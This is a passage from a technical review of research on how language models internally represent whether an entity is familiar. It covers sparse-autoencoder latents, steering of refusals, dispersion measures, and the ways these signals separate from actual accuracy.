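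In the 2-billion-parameter, 26-layer model, the best scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. To find latents that work for every type of entity, Ferrando and colleagues took each latent's lowest score across players, films, songs and cities, and picked the latent whose lowest score was highest. They excluded any latent active on more than 2% of random tokens, since it would not be specific to names. This gave one known-entity latent, at layer 13, and one unknown-entity latent, at layer 15. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (2024) showed a similar pattern.

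The published examples suggest that these latents are sensitive to small changes in a name. The known-entity latent is active for "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-entity latent is active for "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". By contrast, a slightly altered pattern usually counts as familiar under the Hopfield energy. Ferrando and colleagues also tested the models on the titles of 283 songs released after their training data ended. As expected, the unknown-entity latents were active more often and the known-entity latents less often.

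Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, later measured how well the two latents separate known from unknown entities in the original test set of 800. The known-entity latent had an AUROC of 0.874 and the unknown-entity latent 0.745.

### Accuracy in the definition of "known"

These scores already partly reflect accuracy, because the labels come from the model's answers. By definition, the model got at least two answers right about each known entity and none right about unknown ones. A signal that separates the two groups will therefore also tend to separate right answers from wrong ones when researchers pool the entities.

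This doesn't mean the latents can detect errors about a known entity. A film still counts as known when the model gets its director and year right but its genre and screenwriter wrong. The name comes first in these prompts, as in the Obama example, so the latents have the same activations for all four questions.

Lucky guesses can also affect the labels, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model has never encountered an entity but has a 20% chance of guessing each of five attributes correctly. It would get at least two right about 26% of the time, and the entity would count as known. It would get exactly one right about 41% of the time, and the entity would be left out of the test. A known entity can also be mislabeled as unknown, because the model may know it well but not know the attributes in the test. Ferrando and colleagues wanted a reasonable separation of the two groups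 and didn't expect every label to be correct.

### Steering refusals

The latents came from the base version of Gemma 2, which only continues text. Google trained the chat version further, including on examples that encourage it to decline questions it can't answer. Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the same latents affect these refusals, which are separate from refusals of harmful requests.

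Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat model 100 questions about unknown entities, and it declined to answer some of them. They then steered the last token of the name and the tokens that mark the end of the user's message, using the unknown-entity latent, the known-entity latent and, for comparison, ten random latents. Steering with the unknown-entity latent raised refusals to nearly 100% for every type of entity, and it could also make the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Steering with the known-entity latent lowered refusals slightly. In one example, the model normally declined to answer a question about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown, but made up an answer after this steering.

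A further test prevented the model from using the unknown-entity direction at all. For every set of weights that adds to the hidden state, they removed the part that lies along this direction:

$$W^{\mathrm{new}} = W - W d^{\top} d$$

Refusals fell sharply, which suggests that the direction also matters for refusals without steering. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) used a familiarity direction in a newer model, Gemma-4-12B (2026), to raise refusals from 24% to 100% for well-known entities and lower them from 73% to 0% for unknown ones.

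Steering also affected the recall of facts. In Gemma 2 2B, certain attention heads in later layers move an entity's attributes from its name to the end of the prompt. This is the last of the three stages of recall that Geva and colleagues described in older models. Two of these heads, in layers 18 and 20, attend more to the names of known entities than to those of unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced their attention to the name, even for known entities, and steering with the known-entity latent increased it. Recognition may therefore help determine whether the model looks up an entity's attributes, as well as whether it answers, but more attention to the name doesn't ensure that the attribute stored there is right.

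Steering had a smaller effect on the model's explicit judgments. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an entity, the model favored "Yes" even for unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity latent made "Yes" less likely for known entities, and steering with the known-entity latent made it slightly more likely for unknown ones.

### Effects at natural activation levels

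Large interventions can have effects that a latent doesn't have in normal use. Ferrando and colleagues used α between 400 and 550, so the vector they added was about twice as long as the hidden state. Che and Li reproduced the strong effect, raising refusals in Gemma 2 2B from 33% to 79% with α = 400. They then set the unknown-entity latent to a value near the top of its natural range, only at the last token of the name. Refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. Setting the latent there to the much higher value that the original steering reaches raised refusals by 12 points. Since this is far less than the original 46-point rise, much of that effect seems to come from also steering the tokens after the name.

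Che and Li also copied latent values between paired questions about known and unknown entities, whose refusal rates differed by 27.7 points. Copying the unknown-entity latent's value from the unknown question into the known one produced only 12% of this difference, and copying the known-entity latent's value produced 5%. Copying in the other direction removed 7% and 20% of the difference, respectively. None of the four effects was statistically distinguishable from zero.

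In another of their tests, the model answered questions about the video game "Battlefield Play4Free" more accurately than the same questions about "BFP4F", a rarer name for the same game. Across 500 such pairs of names, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points and also raised the activation of the known-entity latent. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the rare one raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the latent's value lowered it by 0.2 points. The latent is more active for the names that lead to more accurate answers, but it doesn't seem to cause the improvement.

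The weak results could mean that single latents represent familiarity poorly. Che and Li therefore repeated the exchange with a direction that uses the whole hidden state, calculated as the difference between the average states for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value from questions about unknown entities to questions about known ones reproduced 89% of the difference in refusals, while copying it the other way removed only 7%. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 27% and 61%. Familiarity can therefore affect refusals at values that occur naturally in the model. Llama's low removal figure may mean that other parts of the model carry the same information and compensate.

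A signal that detects unfamiliar names can even have the wrong effect when used for steering. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about real places and invented ones such as Norlandia. The difference between the two groups' average hidden states separated them perfectly, but steering with it made the model invent more answers. A latent that is active for unrecognized names, different from the one Ferrando and colleagues used, had no effect on refusals even when amplified 50 times. The invented names were also easy to detect, since 83% of them could be classified correctly from the size of the name's initial vector, before any layer had processed it.

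### A latent for uncertain answers

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for latents that distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They used chat models, excluded refusals, and examined a token that comes after the question and before the answer, where the hidden state can reflect the whole question. They ranked the latents by a *t-statistic*, which divides the difference between a latent's average activations for right and wrong answers by the uncertainty in that difference:

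$$t = \frac{\mu_{\mathrm{right}} - \mu_{\mathrm{wrong}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{right}}/n_{\mathrm{right}} + \sigma^2_{\mathrm{wrong}}/n_{\mathrm{wrong}}}}$$

Here μ is the average activation, σ is its standard deviation, and *n* is the number of answers. As before, they chose latents that worked across entity types.

The best latent in Gemma 2B IT, a first-generation Gemma chat model from 2024, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, this latent is active in passages about missing or undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire remains under investigation. Gemma 2 9B had similar latents.

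This uncertainty latent is a more direct test of accuracy than the recognition latents, because researchers selected it for separating right answers from wrong ones. But the test pooled questions about many entities, including ones the model didn't know. As the invented example of 200 subjects showed, a latent can score 0.732 on such a mixture without carrying any information about the particular question.

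### Default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers published an account in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread of what determines whether a larger chat model, Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024), answers. They broke the model's computation into features, which are similar to sparse autoencoder latents. For individual prompts, they drew *attribution graphs*, which show estimates of how strongly each active feature contributes to other features and to the next token.

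One prompt asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model doesn't recognize. Without the usual chat format, the model continued a sentence about Batkin with "Pickleball". This is a reasonable continuation, because such sentences in the training data usually name a sport. In the chat format, it apologized and said it had no definitive record of such a person. The researchers compared this response with the model's answer about Michael Jordan, and proposed the following circuit:

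1. Features that respond to the chat format activate a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question. Refusal is therefore the default.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, also by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the model recognizes the name, features specific to that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features.
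4. Meanwhile, other features promote possible answers. The word "sport" favors the names of sports in general, and the features for Jordan favor basketball.

With Batkin, nothing suppresses the default refusal, so the model apologizes instead of guessing. Hallucination is then a failure to refuse, which can happen when the "known answer" features are active but the answer isn't available.

Interventions mostly supported this account. Activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations. The researchers concluded that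 they had found only part of the mechanism. This conclusion fits Che and Li's later results for Gemma.

### A familiar name without the answer

The circuit also helps explain a hallucination that occurred without any intervention. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not co-author. Asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model said it couldn't confidently name one.

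None of the "known answer" features the researchers had identified was active for Batson. Several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. They partly suppressed the refusal features, and the model gave a plausible title from the right field. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The name alone was apparently enough to override the default refusal, even though the model couldn't recall a paper by Karpathy.

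This single example can't show how often hallucinations arise this way, but it does illustrate the limits of the "known answer" label, since features with that name were active when the model had no correct answer. Their activation was weaker, so a stricter threshold might have caught the error, but it might also have blocked many correct answers about moderately familiar people.

Anthropic's researchers were unsure whether the circuit amounts to self-knowledge. The model may be detecting what it can recall, or it may be guessing from the name what it is likely to know. Both explanations predict the same result for Jordan and Batkin, but they predict different results for a familiar person about whom the model lacks the requested fact. The Karpathy example supports the second explanation. Ferrando and colleagues also describe their latents only as a possible form of self-knowledge, which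 may be specific to recalling facts.

The refusal features can also reflect the persona the model has adopted or how difficult the task appears, not only what the model knows. In an August 2025 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers report that having the model play a child strengthened its "I don't know" features for a question it could normally answer. They also report that a feature for difficult problems influenced the "unknown answer" features.

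### Other defaults and larger models

Kazei found that Qwen3-1.7B, unlike models that refuse by default, usually attempts an answer. It declined 147 of Kazei's 784 questions, and all 147 were about events after its training cutoff. These refusals almost always opened with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff", and one latent that promotes this opening was active in all of them. The same latent was also active for 49% of the wrong answers. Kazei searched the other latents for one that marked wrong answers in general, but found only ones tied to topic, phrasing or format.

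Steering with the latent for the refusal opening made the model begin with a refusal phrase on all 30 questions it had previously answered wrongly. Only about a third of the full responses were refusals, because the model often went on to answer. Steering away from refusal, along a direction from a probe, turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers at the strongest setting, so removing the refusal didn't uncover hidden correct answers.

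Llama 3.2 3B (2024) behaved more like Claude. It declined to answer 97.5% of the questions about events after the cutoff that it didn't get right. Kazei suggests that whether a model answers or declines by default depends on how developers train it after its initial training on text. If so, the same level of familiarity could lead one model to answer and another to decline.

Larger models still have trouble with plausible names they have never encountered. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests that they should have declined. When a request involved a theoretical impossibility, the hallucination rate fell from 84% for models with up to 7 billion parameters to 32% for those with at least 80 billion. For plausible names of things that don't exist, such as unpublished software packages, it fell only from 88% to 61%. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models (2025), which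 differ mainly in size, hallucinated at almost the same rate on these names (79% for the smaller and 80% for the larger). These results can't show whether a model lacked a signal that the name was unfamiliar or had one that didn't affect its response.

In the 2026 workshop paper *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino searched for the signal in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. As in Gemma, it was strongest in the middle layers. The best latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.887 for an ordinary probe, a difference within the margin of error. But steering with this latent did not make the model better at choosing when to refuse.

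Disabling 200 latents together had a clear effect, and an audit of the answers found that the model invented more of them. An initial statistical test against random sets of latents had made the change look like a success. For known entities, the share of wrong answers rose from 62% to 77%, and the share of correct ones fell from 8% to zero. Even before the intervention, wrong answers about entities in the "known" group far outnumbered correct ones.

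## Familiarity scores tested against correct answers

Models register well-known names as familiar and answer more questions about them correctly. The training data could explain both. If a name appears often in the data, so do many of the facts about it, and a familiarity signal can then predict correct answers without carrying any information about those facts. To test whether a signal carries such information, researchers need to measure familiarity, popularity and accuracy on the same entities.

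### Popularity as a common cause

Mallen, Asai and colleagues introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about entities of widely varying popularity, in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). They tested ten models and measured the correlation between the logarithm of a subject's Wikipedia page views and whether the model answered correctly. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 for GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, to about 0.4 for the strongest version of GPT-3. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-3 got 19% right and the much smaller GPT-Neo 6B got 15%.

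The type of question also mattered. Accuracy rose with popularity when the question asked who directed a film, but was high at every level of popularity when it asked for a country, probably because the subject's name often suggests the country. In such cases, a model can be right about a subject it has hardly encountered.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each trivia question. For a question about Dante's birthplace, these were the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000. To test for a causal link, they trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample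 of the questions. Accuracy fell most on the questions that had many relevant documents before the removal.

They also counted every document that mentions the subject, with or without the answer, which is closer to what a familiarity signal measures. This count predicted accuracy overall. But the correlation disappeared among questions whose subject and answer occurred together fewer than five times, so frequent mentions of the subject didn't help when the training data rarely stated the fact.

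Page views are a poor substitute for counts of mentions in the training data when subjects are obscure. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions of 2,000 entities in the 7.4 trillion training tokens of the open OLMo 3 models. They compared the counts with page views using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two measures rank the entities in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The average was 0.76, but the sample contained only the most and least mentioned entities of each type, which tends to raise the correlation. It was 0.10 among the least mentioned entities alone and 0.41 among the most mentioned. A signal that predicts accuracy better than page views may therefore do so only because it better reflects what was in the training data.

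Popularity can also lower accuracy when it belongs to a possible answer instead of the question's subject. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions in which every wrong option was more popular than the right one. Compared with randomly chosen wrong options, this lowered accuracy from 65% to 59% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 63% to 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Llama 3 8B stayed at about 45%.

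### Predicting accuracy from a name

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained a probe to predict what share of questions about an entity a model would answer correctly, using only how the model processes the entity's name. They gave the model the words "This document describes" followed by the name, and took the hidden states at the name's last token from three neighboring layers about three quarters of the way through the network. They rescaled these states and averaged them into a single vector *z*, then computed the prediction as σ(*θ*·*z*), choosing *θ* to minimize the squared difference from the model's actual accuracy. The data covered 3,472 entities from PopQA, with about five questions each, and they tested the probe on entities not used in training.

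Across six models, the probe's predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, which accounts for between a third and a half of the variation in accuracy between entities. Page views reached a correlation of at most 0.32, but this comparison overstates the probe's advantage because a few very popular pages dominate the raw counts. The logarithm of page views is a fairer baseline. In a related task, predicting how much of a generated biography is correct, using a version of this baseline raised the correlation for Vicuna 13B from 0.37 to 0.65, close to the probe's 0.66. The probe still outperformed the stronger baseline in the other tests.

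The probe's score can also fail to drop when the model's accuracy does. Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 7B further on Wikipedia passages about one entity at a time. On average, accuracy on that entity rose by 0.16 and the probe's score for it rose by 0.18. But the extra training made the model worse on other entities, and their scores often didn't reflect this. For 85 such entities, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24 while the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.49. Much of the information was still in the hidden states, where the probe picked it up, but the model no longer turned it into correct answers. When the researchers copied an entity's hidden states from a middle layer to a point near the end of the network, bypassing the layers in between, accuracy returned almost to its original level.

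Like any score computed from a subject's name alone, the probe's prediction is the same for every fact about that subject. Gottesman and Geva point out that a predicted accuracy of 55% for Napoleon does not indicate whether the model can name the military academy he attended.

### Activation dispersion

In two studies from 2026, Brzezinka measured familiarity and accuracy together in newer models. The first, from July, used Bielik, a family of Polish language models, in four sizes from 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Its main signals need no probe. They measure *activation dispersion*, or how evenly activity is distributed over the neurons inside a feed-forward network. If *a<sub>i</sub>* is the activation of neuron *i* in some layer, its share of the total squared activity is

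$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

and the two measures are the *inverse participation ratio* (IPR) and the *spectral entropy* *S*:

$$\mathrm{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

If four neurons are equally active, each has 25% of the activity, so the IPR is 0.25 and the entropy is log 4, or 1.39. If one neuron has 97% of the activity and the other three have 1% each, the IPR rises to 0.94 and the entropy falls to 0.17. Dividing 1 by the IPR gives the effective number of active neurons, which is 4 in the first case and 1.06 in the second. Brzezinka associates unfamiliar names with more dispersed activity, which has a lower IPR and higher entropy. Because a few extreme activations can dominate both measures, the calculation first caps the largest 1% of activations.

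The names came from four domains: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each domain had 42 famous names, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 invented ones. The prompt was a question in Polish about who or what the name was, with a request for a one-sentence answer. Brzezinka took the measurements at the prompt's last token, after the model had processed the whole question but before it started to answer.

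At every model size and in every domain, the better of the two measures separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. A trained probe scored 0.99 to 1.00. These figures come from the best layer for each test, and picking the best of many layers inflates scores even when there is no signal. To check how much, Brzezinka shuffled the athletes' labels thousands of times and picked the best layer again each time. Only 5% of the shuffled runs scored above about 0.71, so layer selection can't explain the much higher real scores.

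The signal also reflects more than how strange a name looks. Dispersion separated famous athletes from obscure real ones at 0.97 to 1.00, about as well as it separated famous athletes from invented ones. It also separated obscure athletes from invented ones, at 0.70 to 0.82, although the models knew little about either group, so something about the invented names themselves must contribute, but much less than familiarity does.

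### Right and wrong answers about famous athletes

Brzezinka then sampled five answers about each athlete and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 grade them. The table compares the grades for famous athletes with how well dispersion separated famous athletes from invented ones.

| Bielik model | AUROC, famous against invented | Famous athletes fully correct, strict grading | All five answers correct, lenient grading |
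|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model distinguished famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but under strict grading it gave no fully correct answers about the famous ones. Accuracy rose steeply with model size, while the familiarity signal was already near its maximum in the smallest model. The strict counts are probably somewhat low, because some answers were cut off at the length limit and unreadable grades counted as incorrect, but the lenient counts rise with size in the same way.

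These results compare models with one another. A harder test is whether, within a single model, the signal separates the famous athletes the model describes correctly from those it gets wrong. Brzezinka tried three cutoffs for how many of the five answers had to be acceptable for an athlete to count as correctly described, which gave twelve combinations of model and cutoff. In the eight combinations with at least eight athletes in each group, dispersion scored 0.68 to 0.78 and the probe 0.58 to 0.93, with no consistent pattern across models, cutoffs or layers.

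Most of these scores are close to what selecting the best layer can produce by chance, particularly with only 42 athletes. The exception is the probe's 0.93 for the largest model, which may reflect a real signal for accuracy, but the incorrect group had only nine athletes. For that model, dispersion scored 0.68, while a simpler measure, the entropy of the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer, scored 0.70. In Brzezinka's example, dispersion can show that the model has never encountered "Roman Lewandowicz", an invented name, but not whether it is about to credit the footballer Robert Lewandowski with a made-up world championship.

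Brzezinka concludes that *semantic entropy*, which measures how widely several sampled answers differ in meaning, is better at this task. Calculated from the five answers per athlete, it scored 0.78, 0.83 and 0.87 at separating correct from incorrect cases in the three larger models. These figures aren't comparable with those for famous athletes alone, because the test pooled all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones. A signal that only distinguished famous names from the rest would also do well on this mixture, as in the invented example of 200 subjects. If the models got none of the obscure or invented athletes right, such a signal would score 0.84, 0.86 and 0.89, slightly higher than semantic entropy in each model. Semantic entropy may still be better for famous athletes, but this comparison doesn't show that.

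The Bielik models almost never declined to answer. Their 2,520 answers, two thirds of them about obscure or invented athletes, included two refusals and one hedged reply. The request for a single sentence may have discouraged refusals, but Gemma-4-12B, given the same prompts, refused all five times for 28 of the obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones. Bielik's activations contained the information needed to decline, but training apparently hadn't taught the models to use it to refuse.

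### Familiarity across the popularity range

Famous names are easy to tell from invented ones, so near-perfect scores leave little room for differences between models. For the second study, Brzezinka collected 1,200 real Polish entities from the same four domains, divided them into ten equal groups, or *deciles*, by their page views on Polish Wikipedia, and added 240 invented names. The study covered twelve models from four families: Bielik, PLLuM (another Polish family), Gemma 4 and Qwen3. The familiarity score came from a probe trained to separate names in the three most-viewed deciles from invented ones.

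If familiarity is a matter of degree, the score should be higher for more popular real entities. This held for the Polish model families, where Spearman's ρ between the score and page views was 0.35 to 0.57 for the Bielik models and 0.28 to 0.36 for PLLuM. The correlation was only 0.09 for both Gemma 4 models and ranged from about zero to 0.11 for Qwen3. The Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models usually distinguished real names from invented ones, but their scores were barely related to popularity.

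Training on Polish text seems to explain the difference. PLLuM-12B had a correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.10 for Mistral NeMo, the model it was built from. The 8-billion-parameter PLLuM model had a correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.19 for Llama 3.1, its base model. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the smallest Bielik model had a far higher correlation than Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters. The score thus depends on the model's training data as well as on how popular the entity is.

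The language of the question mattered less. Brzezinka tested six Bielik and Gemma models on the same names in Polish and English questions. Probes trained in one language retained 96% to 101% of their AUROC in the other. On names that the probes had not been trained on, they retained 98% to 100% in the Bielik models but only 74% to 93% in the Gemma models.

For the largest model in each family, Brzezinka also had Claude grade five answers about each of 240 real entities. Bielik-11B's share of correct answers rose from 6% in the least popular decile to 68% in the most popular, as did its familiarity scores. In the most popular decile, PLLuM-12B reached 43% and Qwen3-14B reached 16%. Gemma-4-12B showed no clear trend with refusals included, because Claude often graded them as correct. Among the questions it answered, its accuracy rose from 0% to 25%.

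The grades are somewhat uncertain because no person checked them, although OpenAI's GPT-5.2 regraded a fifth of the answers and agreed with Claude on 90% of those. Each decile also contained only 24 graded entities per model. Both studies come from a single author and use Polish questions, so other researchers still need to repeat them in other languages.

Popularity could drive both familiarity and accuracy, so their parallel rise doesn't show that the familiarity score adds any information beyond page views. Brzezinka leaves this question open in one passage but reports a test of it in another. After accounting for page views and domain, the familiarity score still helped predict errors, with p = 0.013 for Bielik-11B and p < 0.001 for Qwen3-14B. These p-values make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't measure the size of the improvement. Qwen3 also gave mostly correct answers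 about only 7 of the 240 entities, which is a small basis for any conclusion. Page views track training exposure poorly for obscure entities, so the score may just be a better measure of exposure, with no information specific to accuracy.

The paper's other evidence points the opposite way. Brzezinka writes that abstaining based on the probe worked better for Bielik than abstaining based on page views, and gives areas under the risk-coverage curve of 0.662 for the probe and 0.606 for page views. But a smaller area means fewer errors, as the paper notes elsewhere, so these figures favor page views. The paper's main comparison also gives the probe's area as 0.701, not 0.662. Unless 0.662 and 0.606 were swapped, page views alone were the better guide to when Bielik should answer.

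### Steering refusals in Gemma-4-12B

Gemma-4-12B was the only one of the four largest models that declined any questions, so Brzezinka could test whether familiarity affects refusals only in that model. Among the famous athletes, dispersion separated the seven that Gemma refused to describe from the others with an AUROC of 0.96. To test for a causal effect, Brzezinka computed a direction at layer 30 as the difference between the average hidden states for famous athletes and for obscure and invented ones. Steering with this direction could raise refusals to 100% for famous athletes and lower them to 0% for unknown ones.

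When steering removed the refusals, Gemma invented biographies. It gave coherent answers about 100% of the unknown athletes, up from 27%. Making a name seem familiar changed whether the model answered, but couldn't supply facts it lacked. Steering along random directions of the same length never caused a refusal, and at high strength it made the text incoherent.

A second direction, calculated at layer 44 from the difference between refused and answered questions, had a more limited effect. Steering against it cut refusals for unknown athletes from 73% to 36%, but steering along it didn't make the model refuse questions about famous athletes. Brzezinka interprets the first direction as an earlier representation of familiarity and the second as a later representation of the refusal itself.

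The size of these effects should be treated cautiously. Brzezinka tested the familiarity direction on the same athletes it came from and applied the steering to every token, so the results don't show how much the model normally relies on this direction. The method of counting refusals can also affect the results. In Che and Li's steering experiment on Gemma 2, matching set phrases gave a count of 369 refusals among 400 steered responses, while a more careful classification of the same responses gave 316. Brzezinka also used a list of phrases, but when another model checked 60 steered answers, the two methods agreed 95% of the time.

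Gemma's refusals also depend on more than familiarity. In the second study's data, Gemma declined to answer 52% to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about cities. Brzezinka attributes the difference to a general caution about biographies.

### Abstaining before or after an answer

A familiarity signal is available before the model writes anything, so a system could use it to decide whether to answer, abstain or search for a document. Mallen and colleagues used page views to decide when to search. Semantic entropy requires several complete answers and another model to compare their meanings. Brzezinka compared both kinds of signal on 320 names per model, 80 of them invented. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, and its last row gives the error rate without abstention.

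| Signal used to abstain (lower is better) | Bielik-11B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3-14B | PLLuM-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity probe, before answering | 0.701 | 0.712 | 0.923 | 0.852 |
| Dispersion, before answering | 0.719 | 0.771 | 0.916 | 0.852 |
| Semantic entropy, after five answers | 0.697 | 0.381 | 0.944 | 0.811 |
| No abstention | 0.841 | 0.600 | 0.978 | 0.922 |

For Bielik, a random ranking would have an expected area of 0.84 and an ideal one about 0.55, so the probe achieves roughly half of the possible improvement. Semantic entropy averaged 0.708 over the four models, better than the probe's 0.797. Nearly all of this advantage comes from Gemma, because the grader often counted its refusals as correct answers. Without Gemma, the averages are 0.817 for semantic entropy and 0.825 for the probe. Among only the questions Gemma answered, Brzezinka found that 90% of the answers were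 wrong and none of the signals helped much.

On real entities alone, semantic entropy separated correct from incorrect answers more consistently than the probe did. Its AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.81 for all four models, while the probe's was 0.91 for Qwen3, 0.76 for Bielik, 0.72 for PLLuM and 0.41 for Gemma, where the refusals again distorted the result. The differences between the best and second-best methods were within the margin of error for every model.

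The design of the abstention test also favors familiarity signals. A quarter of the names were invented, so any answer describing them was wrong, and most of the real names were unfamiliar to the models. A system can avoid many of these errors just by detecting unfamiliar names, but that wouldn't prevent mistakes about familiar ones such as Robert Lewandowski.

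## Wrong answers about familiar subjects

A model that attributes a made-up world championship to Robert Lewandowski was trained on a great deal of text about him, so the error must have a source other than unfamiliarity. The model may have a strong link to the wrong fact, give too little weight to part of the question, or have stored the right fact but failed to produce it. A score for how familiar the name is will be high in all of these cases.

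### Associated and unassociated errors

Cheang and colleagues aimed to separate errors that draw on what a model has learned about the subject from errors that don't. A model that gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace is using a real link between Obama and Chicago, one that would correctly answer a question about where he taught law. (The paper's own example asks where Obama studied, but he studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.) If the model uses the same link for both questions, its internal state may look much the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

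The Obama example is only an illustration. Cheang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 12,293 prompts about people in Wikidata, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". The prompts asked for a father, mother, spouse or date of birth because each of these has a single answer that is hard to guess from the name. The researchers marked each answer right or wrong and sorted the wrong ones as follows.

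1. Run the prompt normally and record the model's probabilities for the next token.
2. Run it again while blocking attention to the subject's tokens, so that information about the subject can't reach the end of the prompt.
3. Measure how far the probabilities moved.
4. Call the error *associated* if they moved further than the average for correct answers, and *unassociated* otherwise.

The measure in step 3 is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. If *P* and *Q* are the probabilities before and after blocking, and *M* is their average, then

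$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

The divergence is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose a model gives Chicago a probability of 80%, which drops to 10% when it can't use Obama's name. If we treat all other continuations as one outcome, the divergence is 0.40. If the model gives Portland 30% as Brenda Johnston's birthplace and 20% without the name, the divergence is only 0.01. If the average for correct answers were 0.3, the first error would be associated and the second unassociated.

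| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors make up 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's, and they are concentrated on popular subjects. In the lowest of the three page-view bands, 1% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the highest band, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Associated errors therefore rise from about 1% to 29% of Llama's errors, but unassociated errors are still more than twice as common even for the best-known people. A model can have plenty of information about a famous person and still name a spouse without using much of it.

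### Detection and refusal

Inside the model, associated errors look much like correct answers. In Llama, the hidden states at the subject's name had about the same length in both cases, while those for unassociated errors were about 5% shorter in the middle layers. The difference was larger at the last token of the prompt, where Cheang and colleagues compared the hidden states of different prompts by cosine similarity (1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles). By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but only to about 0.5 among unassociated errors. Information about each subject makes these states differ, and when little of it reaches the last token, they stay close to what the wording of the prompt produces by itself.

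This resemblance makes associated errors hard to detect. Cheang and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, and tested them on 200 of each. The table gives the probes' AUROCs for Llama, along with those of two signals that need no access to hidden states.

| Signal | Correct against associated errors | Correct against unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's last token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
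| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the prompt's last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views and answer probability do not help detect associated errors. Agreement among five sampled answers did slightly better, scoring 0.62, compared with 0.84 for unassociated errors. The best probe's 0.69 is clearly above chance, so the hidden states contain some information about which of these answers are wrong. The probe had only 2,000 training examples, so it may have missed some of this information.

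Training the model to refuse questions also works less well for associated errors. Cheang and colleagues trained one version of Llama to refuse questions that had produced unassociated errors, while keeping its correct answers to others. It then refused 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors. A second version, trained in the same way on associated errors, refused only 33% of new questions that had produced associated errors.

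The first version also declined 28% of the questions with associated errors and 29.5% of those the original model had answered correctly. It was therefore no more likely to decline when a false link would have misled it than when it would have answered correctly.

### How much the sorting rule explains

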